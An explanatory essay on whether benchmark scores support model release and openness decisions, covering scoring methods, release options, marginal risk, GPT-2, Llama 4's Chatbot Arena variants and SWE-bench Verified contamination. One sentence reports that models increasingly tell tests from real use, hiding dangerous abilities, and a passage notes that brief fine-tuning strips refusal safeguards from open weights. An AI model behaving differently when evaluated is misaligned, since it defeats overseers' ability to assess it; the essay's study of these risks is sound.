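# Whether public benchmark scores justify model release and openness decisions

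## Benchmarks, release options and the arguments that link them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. AI companies usually announce a new model with a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of its rivals. Some also cite these comparisons when explaining whether and how they will release the model. A developer may argue that its model is good enough to sell, that giving it away adds little danger because equally capable models are already available, or that it is too capable to release to the public. How far a score can support any of these decisions depends first on how it was produced.

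### How a score is made

The simplest benchmark design is question and answer. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 expert-level questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI refined it from an earlier test, Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models, puts each question to a model once, without web search or other tools, and asks for an explanation, an answer and a level of confidence. A second AI model marks the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the official one, and the score is the percentage of right answers. The tester's choices still affect the score. For example, 272 questions include a picture, and a model that cannot process images receives only the text but is still scored out of 1,000.

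Agent tests give the model a job to do with tools. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 jobs in fields such as software engineering, system administration and security. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed it with the open-source community. The model works at the command line of an isolated computer, where it issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next one, for at most 500 steps. A separate program checks the outcome, and the model gets credit for a job only if every check succeeds. Artificial Analysis runs each job three times and averages the 198 attempts, so each job counts for about 1.5 percentage points of the score.

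A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, instructions and limits on steps and time. The same model can score differently in different harnesses. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, gives models the original files. Artificial Analysis first extracts the text and page images, and it uses a different judge model. It warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Surge AI's.

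For tasks with no single right answer, testers have a judge compare two models' responses and pick the better one. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, the judges are human visitors. On GDPval-AA, which has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, they are AI models that are not shown which model wrote each response. A statistical procedure turns the choices into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. On the standard scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of comparisons. These ratings are purely relative, so the top-rated model may still do poor work. Artificial Analysis sets the GDPval-AA scale by assigning 1,600 points to one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

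A composite index averages several tests into one number. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench 4.0 contribute 10% each. The four tests with the largest weights, 15% each, cover simulated business projects, changes to open-source software, scientific computing and factual knowledge, the last of which also penalises false answers. The business projects produce an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts before averaging by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 25%.

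An average can hide large differences between subjects. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, with about 41 in knowledge work and 13 in science. Raschka also cautions that differences between totals from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The index mixes public benchmarks, whose tasks anyone can obtain, with held-out tests, whose tasks developers cannot train on. HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are public, so their tasks or answers can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. None of the nine tests is designed to measure how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

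### From internal use to open weights

A developer can keep a finished model private, publish it, or choose an option in between. These options differ in who can use the model and in what the developer can do afterwards.

| Release option | Who can use the model | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Full control |
| Selected users | Vetted partners, under an agreement | Can watch use and end access |
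| Public service | Anyone with an account | Can monitor, limit and block users, and change or withdraw the model |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | Anyone who downloads it, except for uses the licence forbids | Can take legal action over breaches it learns of |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Anyone who downloads it, for almost any purpose | Almost none over existing copies |

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data and full code, so the term "open-source" often overstates how much the developer has shared. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache come from ordinary software and deal mainly with copyright and redistribution.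 Restrictive licences forbid particular uses, but enforcement is weak. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, despite an explicit prohibition in the licence.

Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, first let vetted security partners examine its model GLM-5.3, then opened a public service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Weights can leak before their planned release, however. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

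The large jump in the table is between a public service and open weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer can do while the model runs on its own servers: monitor requests, limit their rate, identify users and shut off those who misuse it. The developer can do none of this when the model is a file on somebody else's computer. People can copy the file indefinitely, and the developer can't recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, calls open release one-directional because a closed model can become open later but not the reverse. If the developer finds a flaw, a corrected version helps only those who install it.

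Safeguards also weaken when people can run a model themselves. They can leave out the safeguards that surround the model on the developer's servers, such as request filters and account checks. Other safeguards come from training the model to refuse harmful requests. This training adjusts the model's weights, and anyone who holds the weights can adjust them again. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can undo it, and that users who adapt a model for innocent purposes sometimes damage its safeguards by accident. Excluding dangerous material from the original training data gives longer-lasting protection, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

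The cost of running a large open-weight model offers some protection against misuse. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the processors needed to run DeepSeek v3 locally cost at least $256,000. But a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the modified version for everyone else. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced user could get it to do. Benchmark scores for the model as released do not measure this.

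### Three arguments from a score

What follows from a score depends on the premises that a developer adds to it, and developers often leave these unstated. The merit argument is the most familiar:

1. The new model scores about as high as rival models that people already use.
2. A model with such scores works well enough, and behaves reliably enough, for the people who will depend on it.

Conclusion: the model is ready, or worth releasing.

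Scores can establish the first premise, but the second requires a standard of readiness and evidence about the intended use. The Intelligence Index, for example, consists mainly of English text, so a company that serves Hindi speakers learns little from it about whether a model can do the work it needs, even if the model's score ties with the best.

The no-added-risk argument reaches a similar conclusion from a concern about harm:

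1. People can already obtain models that score as high as the new one.
2. Models with equal scores are equally useful to someone who wants to do harm.
3. Anyone who would misuse the new model could and would use an existing one to the same effect.

Conclusion: releasing the new model adds little risk.

Tests of dangerous abilities can support the second premise, but no score can establish the third, which concerns people's behaviour. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) breaks the third premise into three conditions. Malicious users must know that the existing model can help them, must be able to switch to it easily, and must gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can complement each other. They add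 that harm from accidents, such as bad health advice, grows with the number of people exposed, regardless of rival models.

The second premise, that models with equal scores are equally useful for causing harm, can also be false. A closed model that refuses dangerous requests may have the same scores as an open-weight model without working safeguards, yet a malicious user can get far more help from the open one.

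In the danger argument, a high score counts against release:

1. The model scores very high on tests of an ability that people could use to do harm.
2. If the developer released the model, serious harm would probably follow.
3. Holding it back would prevent enough of that harm to justify the loss of its benefits.

Conclusion: the developer must hold the model back.

A benchmark score cannot show that a model's abilities will probably lead to harm. That also depends on who wants to do harm, what else they need and how good the defences are. Other industries estimate the probability of harm directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds in place of such a probability, which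 nobody has calculated. These thresholds are levels of ability at which the developers' policies require stronger safeguards.

A low score does not prove that a model is safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release.

### Marginal and absolute risk

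The no-added-risk argument and the danger argument can both seem right about the same model because they often refer to different kinds of risk. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is already available. Marginal risk is the risk its release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Suppose twelve fraudsters a year would succeed with a new model's help, but eleven of them would have succeeded anyway with an older one. The absolute risk is twelve frauds a year and the marginal risk is one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) considers the marginal risk of open-weight models relative to closed models and older technology such as web search.

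The estimate of how much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. Suppose twelve fraudsters a year succeed with a model's help. If only three of them could have succeeded with the technology of 2023, the model adds nine frauds a year relative to that baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed company policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

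Small marginal risks can also add up when each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each added one fraud a year, every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total rose by ten frauds a year. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They still regard marginal risk as a sensible measure in general, partly because absolute risk is so hard to estimate for rare catastrophes. They object to using a competitor's model as the baseline when no one tracks the total.

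### GPT-2

The danger argument and the appeal to rivals' models both figured in the release of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed record scores on several language tests. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and more than 92% for humans. OpenAI nevertheless withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published one less than a tenth of that size, because it feared that people would use the model's fluent text for fake news, impersonation and spam, risks that none of the tests measured.

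OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 in May, partly because it believed many others could already train a comparable system. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI released the full model in November. It cited a survey in which readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest version, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. It added that others had released larger models since August and that motivated actors could replicate such models without its help.

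OpenAI had no way to establish that a rival's model was as dangerous as GPT-2. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company's report on the GPT-2 release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that it was unclear how to compare the potential for misuse of two models with different strengths. They gave the example of GROVER, which produced believable news more reliably than GPT-2, although GPT-2's more general training could make it easier to misuse in other ways.

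## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena: choosing which scores to publish

The merit argument's first premise is false if people receive a different model from the one that earned the score. This happened when Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025. The launch also shows two forms of selective reporting, which means publishing only the favourable scores, model variants or comparison models.

### What Meta published

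On 5 April Meta released the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it was still training. The AI Economy's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) mentions a report that Meta had delayed the launch several times because the models missed its own benchmark targets. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), compared the models with named rivals.

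| Model | Status at launch | Meta's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | Weights public | Better than Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Mistral 3.1 on a broad range of benchmarks |
| Maverick | Weights public | Better than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, and about level with DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding |
| "Experimental chat version" of Maverick | Not released | A rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena |
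| Behemoth | Still in training | Better than GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks |

Meta's choice of rivals made Behemoth look stronger. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Meta did limit its claim to non-reasoning models further down in its post. Outsiders never got to run the tests themselves. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly.

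The Chatbot Arena rating attracted the most attention. It put Maverick second overall, above GPT-4o and just below Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. But Meta had entered a version optimised for conversation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that several testers found the model performed quite differently on other platforms, even when they used the instructions Meta recommended.

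The leaderboard's operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, responded within days in a statement of 8 April, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They said that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human judges. They published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that this version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models.

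Neowin reported that a Meta executive denied accusations that the company had manipulated Llama 4's benchmark results. When Meta published the Chatbot Arena score, it disclosed in the same sentence that the score came from an experimental chat version. But because Meta cited the score as evidence of Maverick's value for money, readers could easily assume it applied to the model they were about to download.

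### How votes become ratings

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own requests, do not know which two models are answering, and may declare a tie. A simple win rate would be misleading, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The operators therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model *i* a strength β. The probability that visitors prefer model *i* to model *j* is

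P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

A computer finds the set of strengths that best fits all the recorded votes. The operators then multiply each strength by a constant and add a starting value to get an Elo-style rating, R. On the standard scale, the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

The experimental Maverick was rated 1417. Against a rival rated 1367, a difference of 50 points, the formula gives it an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 0.57. Leaving ties aside, visitors would be expected to prefer Maverick in about 57 of 100 comparisons.

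Each rating also has a margin of error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. The operators account for these margins when ranking models, since two models with overlapping margins may be equally good. But the method relies on the votes behind each published rating being an unbiased sample, which they are not if a developer tests many versions in private and publishes only the highest rating.

### Meta's 27 private variants

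*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how often developers did this. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the result. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open-weight models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than closed models did.

The researchers combined several sets of records covering about two million votes, 243 public models and 42 developers. The leaderboard's published data left out private tests, so from January to March 2025 they looked for these with a script that visited the site about 150 times a day and asked the unnamed models who they were and who had trained them. The site discards votes after a model reveals its identity, so the 5,864 comparisons they collected did not affect the ratings.

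"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten to Google. It found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images.

These counts are approximate because models sometimes give wrong answers about their origin, and a model that another company built on Llama might name Meta as its maker. The period also coincided with Meta's launch, which makes Meta look unusual next to developers that were between launches. But *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reported that the operators confirmed helping Meta test Llama 4 before release, and they did not dispute the number in their detailed reply to the study.

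Singh and colleagues could see the variants but not their ratings, so they could not measure what Meta gained. They tested the effect with Cohere's models instead. They submitted two identical copies of a small model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

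Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer that can submit the same model repeatedly and keep the best result will benefit from that noise.

### The best of N

The size of that profit is easy to estimate. Suppose a developer submits N equally good variants with a true rating of μ. Chance pushes some measured ratings above μ and others below it, with a standard error of σ. If these errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest rating is expected to be

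E[best] = μ + c × σ

where c depends only on the number of variants. For 27 variants c is about 2.0, so with a standard error of 10 points, the best variant is expected to score about 20 points above the truth. A standard error of 10 is realistic: it corresponds to a margin of about 20 points either way, roughly what Cohere's identical copies had.

More votes reduce the error in a model's rating. Against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, the standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes.

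| Equally good variants | c | Expected excess after 1,200 votes each | Expected excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

A model with a 20-point lead over another wins only 53% of their comparisons, but that lead can still move it up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Cohere's identical copies scored 17 points apart, and four other models ranked between them.

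Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures conflict. Their summary of findings gives about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the study, attributes the larger figures to the spread of ratings that Singh and colleagues chose for their simulation. It also says they confused luck with real differences between variants, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

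The calculation changes if the variants really differ in quality. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of about 22 points (the square root of 20² + 10²), and the highest is expected to be about 45 points above the variants' average. About 36 of those points reflect a real advantage, and the other 9 are luck.

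If the developer releases the best-scoring variant, its published score is about 9 points too high, and later votes will correct it. If as many people vote after the release as before, the excess falls by half. But if the developer publishes that variant's score and releases an average one, the published score overstates the released model's rating by about 45 points. More votes for the tested variant cannot correct this, because nobody is voting on the released model.

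The Maverick case resembles the second situation. Meta had adapted the experimental version for conversation, so much of its high rating probably reflected a real advantage with Arena's visitors. The downloadable model did not have that advantage. Luck may have added some points, but Meta's main fault was publishing the experimental version's score alongside the downloadable model's weights.

### Practising on the Arena's questions

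Private tests also give developers data. A developer that hosts its own model for the Arena receives every request visitors send to it. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers often has to rely on public data or ask the Arena's operators for 20% of the data involving its model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

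Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, and accused the researchers of counting only 8.8%. Much of this dispute arises because the researchers counted fully open-source models, whose developers share more than the weights, separately from open-weight ones. Their two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The differences arose partly because the site showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. The site had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to be affected than closed ones.

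These removals can distort the ratings of the remaining models. In one simulation, the researchers removed one of four models just as the typical questions were changing. The final ranking differed from the ranking with all four models, because votes on the removed model reflected only the old questions.

Access to visitors' requests is valuable because people often ask the same things. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain from such data, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model. The amount of training was the same for each, but 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena visitors, and GPT-4o judged the answers against those of an older Llama model.

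| Share of training examples from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The extra data made the model much better at handling the kind of request that Arena visitors send, but not more knowledgeable. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its general knowledge score fell slightly.

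Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and fixed questions, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's rankings. But that correlation compares existing models and does not prove that training for one test will raise scores equally on the other. The researchers also did not observe Meta training on Arena data, though they think it likely that developers use the data they receive. The experiment does show that training on Arena-style questions can produce a high score on them.

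### What the operators changed

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no right to withdraw it | Arena gives the results of unreleased models privately to their developers, which may withdraw a model during testing |
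| Limit private variants, for example to three per developer at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, with no stated limit except the system's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Arena reserves the right to retire models and sets no shares |
| Choose comparisons that most reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
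| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The operators thus adopted transparency measures for their own work more readily than limits on developers. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, they started the list of retired models in June 2025 and promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July.

Arena also addressed the effect of luck. In its reply to the study, it had planned to mark a new model's score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The rule it introduced covers more models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 every model that its developer first tested anonymously has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release.

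Another rule, in Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses what Meta did. A developer may publish a score up to two weeks before the model's general release, but must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again.

Under these rules, readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried. The operators first responded to the study by saying that they publish only the released model's score. Willison objected that this ignored the main problem, because developers could still submit dozens of models, pick the best one and keep the other scores secret. The hidden scores would also help outsiders judge how reliably a company builds good models, since a company with one excellent variant and 26 poor ones looks the same on the leaderboard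 as a company with 27 excellent ones.

### What the score meant for the release

The inflated score supported the merit argument. In its announcement to developers and companies choosing a model to build on, Meta presented the score as evidence that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost. Some news coverage repeated the claim without the qualification. Beebom, for example, claimed in the headline of *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* that the models beat GPT-4o and Grok 3 on the Arena. A company that downloaded Maverick because of the score got a model that Arena visitors rated lower than GPT-4o.

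Meta's other evidence for Maverick did not depend on the Arena. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models' documentation, treats the 1417 rating as a marketing claim, separate from the benchmark results in the official description of the released models. Correcting the rating therefore removed one reason to prefer Maverick to its rivals, but did not show that it was unfit for release.

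Llama 4's Chatbot Arena score had little to do with Meta's case for openness. The company wrote that openness drives innovation and is good for developers, Meta and the world. These reasons would have been the same with a lower score, although Meta later moved towards closed models. On safety, it described data filters, tools for screening requests and attempts to provoke harmful answers. It did not claim that comparable scores from rival models made the weights safe to publish.

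The inflated score would have mattered more if another developer had made that argument using Maverick as its comparison model. The score made it look as if the public already had an open-weight model almost as good as the best closed ones, so a developer relying on it would have set the baseline too high and underestimated the marginal risk of releasing its own model. The Arena is a poor basis for such a comparison anyway, because its visitors vote for the answers they prefer and do not test whether a model could help someone do serious harm.

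## SWE-bench Verified: when a public test stops measuring ability

A developer can publish the score of the exact model it releases and still mislead people if the test no longer measures the ability they care about. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of programming ability for a year and a half. OpenAI helped create it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

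### Repairing old bugs

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from a real report of a bug or missing feature on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The model receives the report and the project's code as it stood before the project's programmers solved the problem, and must change the code to solve it. In one task, Django, a toolkit for building websites, wrongly accepts usernames that end in a line break. Django's programmers fixed this by changing the end of two text patterns.

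A program grades the answer by running two groups of tests that the model never sees. One group fails on the old code and should pass on correctly repaired code. The other passes on both, so a failure there means the model has broken something else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from SWE-bench, a larger 2023 benchmark that contained many unfair or unclear tasks. Software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connected the test to the company's safety policy, in which a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy. A high score could therefore support either the merit argument or the danger argument.

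SWE-bench Verified suited the score tables published at model launches because it used real programming work, needed no human judges and produced a single percentage. Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies also use coding scores to choose which AI tools to buy.

### Tests that reject correct answers

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

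The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from the Pylint project, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmers fixed three bugs at once and the tests check all three.

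The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, but OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the other 362 may also contain faults. Even that minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated for the research group Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, after examining 40 unsolved tasks.

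If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But in April 2026 Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators, wrote on the forum Hacker News that an Anthropic model had reached 93.9%. At that score the model failed about 30 tasks, so it must have passed more than 50 of the faulty ones. Some of these passes may be fair, since a model that has learned a project's naming conventions can sometimes guess the name a test requires, but the model may also have seen the answers.

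At 93.9% the benchmark is close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so near the maximum that a test can't separate them. Small differences were unreliable even before that. If the tasks are a random sample of similar work, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all models attempt the same tasks, but a one-point lead is only five tasks.

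In reply to OpenAI's criticism, Press said that every benchmark eventually saturates and that models scoring below 93.9% still have room to improve. Another participant in the Hacker News discussion accepted that a model scoring 90% is better than one scoring 40%, but not that 93% is better than 90%, because at that level nobody can tell memorization from reasoning. Both points seem right. The test can still separate weak models from strong ones, but launch tables mostly compare strong models with each other.

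### How answers get into training data

Contamination needs no dishonesty. For the Django task, it could happen like this:

1. Someone reports the username bug on GitHub, and Django's programmers publish the repair. Every later version of Django contains it.
2. The benchmark's creators turn the report and the old code into a task, and publish the repair as the reference answer.
3. An AI developer collects public code and web pages to train a model. The collection includes a recent version of Django, and perhaps the original discussion, the release notes or the benchmark itself.
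4. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict this text, and the model memorises parts of it, especially parts that occur many times.
5. During the test, the bug report prompts the model to reproduce what it has memorised.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often the third step is possible. For six bug-fixing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, it found that more than 85% of the benchmarks' source repositories were in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training. More than half of the repairs were still present in those repositories.

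OpenAI looked for memorised answers by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answer and could change its approach, while a judge model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only the Django username task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new text patterns and the line numbers of the change.

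The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores, particularly those of open-weight models. But OpenAI's evidence also counts against its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes.

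### Detecting contamination

OpenAI's questioning tests recall. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) used a simpler version, in which models saw only a project's name and a bug report and had to name the faulty file. The paper reports up to 76% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, against at most 53% for repositories outside the benchmark. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each bug report piece by piece and had experts judge whether the model's replies contained details it had not yet received. Every model they examined showed clear signs of memorisation on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the repair or its tests on more than 18%.

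Recall tests can miss memorized information that affects a model's answers but that the model can't reproduce. They also don't show how much of the score comes from memorization, because a model that has memorized a fix might have been able to solve the problem without it.

To estimate the effect on scores, Chen and colleagues rewrote the repositories so that the code worked as before but looked unfamiliar. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote the parts near the bug.

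| Model | Score on original tasks | Score on rewritten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its large drop isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug reports made little difference.

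Lower scores could also mean that the rewritten code was harder to work with. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 17.27% of them both before and after rewriting. This supports their explanation but does not settle it. GPT-5.4-mini's score had fallen by about a quarter on the old tasks, and the same fall on the new ones would mean losing only four or five of its 19 successes, a difference that chance could hide. Rewriting also removes familiarity that is useful in real work, since many programmers who use AI work with Django.

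Fresh tasks are the most direct protection against contamination, but they don't stay fresh, and their scores are hard to compare with scores on older tasks. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% on the new tasks, and nobody can say how much of that gap of almost 30 points comes from contamination and how much from harder tasks.

Wu and colleagues removed the tasks whose answers a model had probably seen. They first tested whether the model could complete distinctive lines from a repository, which would suggest that the repository was in its training data. They then checked whether the repair was still in the code when the model's developer stopped collecting training data. For most leading entries, this left 174 of the 500 tasks. In relative terms, a model from 2023 scored 42.5% lower on the remaining tasks than on the full set, but one from 2025 scored only 5.2% lower.

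Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models depend less on memory. Another explanation is that the 174 tasks are no longer clean. Wu and colleagues looked for repairs in recent versions of the code, but Brand and Denain note that public training collections also contain bug reports and proposed changes, where a repair remains after programmers have replaced it in the code.

Other checks compare the answers themselves. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity between models' successful solutions to its own tasks and the original programmers' code. That makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model can memorize the idea of a solution and write different code. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) looks for models that give the same answer in separate sessions. But a short fix may have only one sensible form, so identical answers can also occur without memorization.

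Press (2026) rejects the claim that public data makes the benchmark invalid, because scores started near 0% even though the answers were already public. Those low scores are good evidence that exposure alone does not produce a high score. They are weaker evidence for later models, whose developers collected data after the benchmark had become famous.

### Whether the tasks represent the ability

An uncontaminated test could still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" and "coding ability" in AI models can't be observed directly either.

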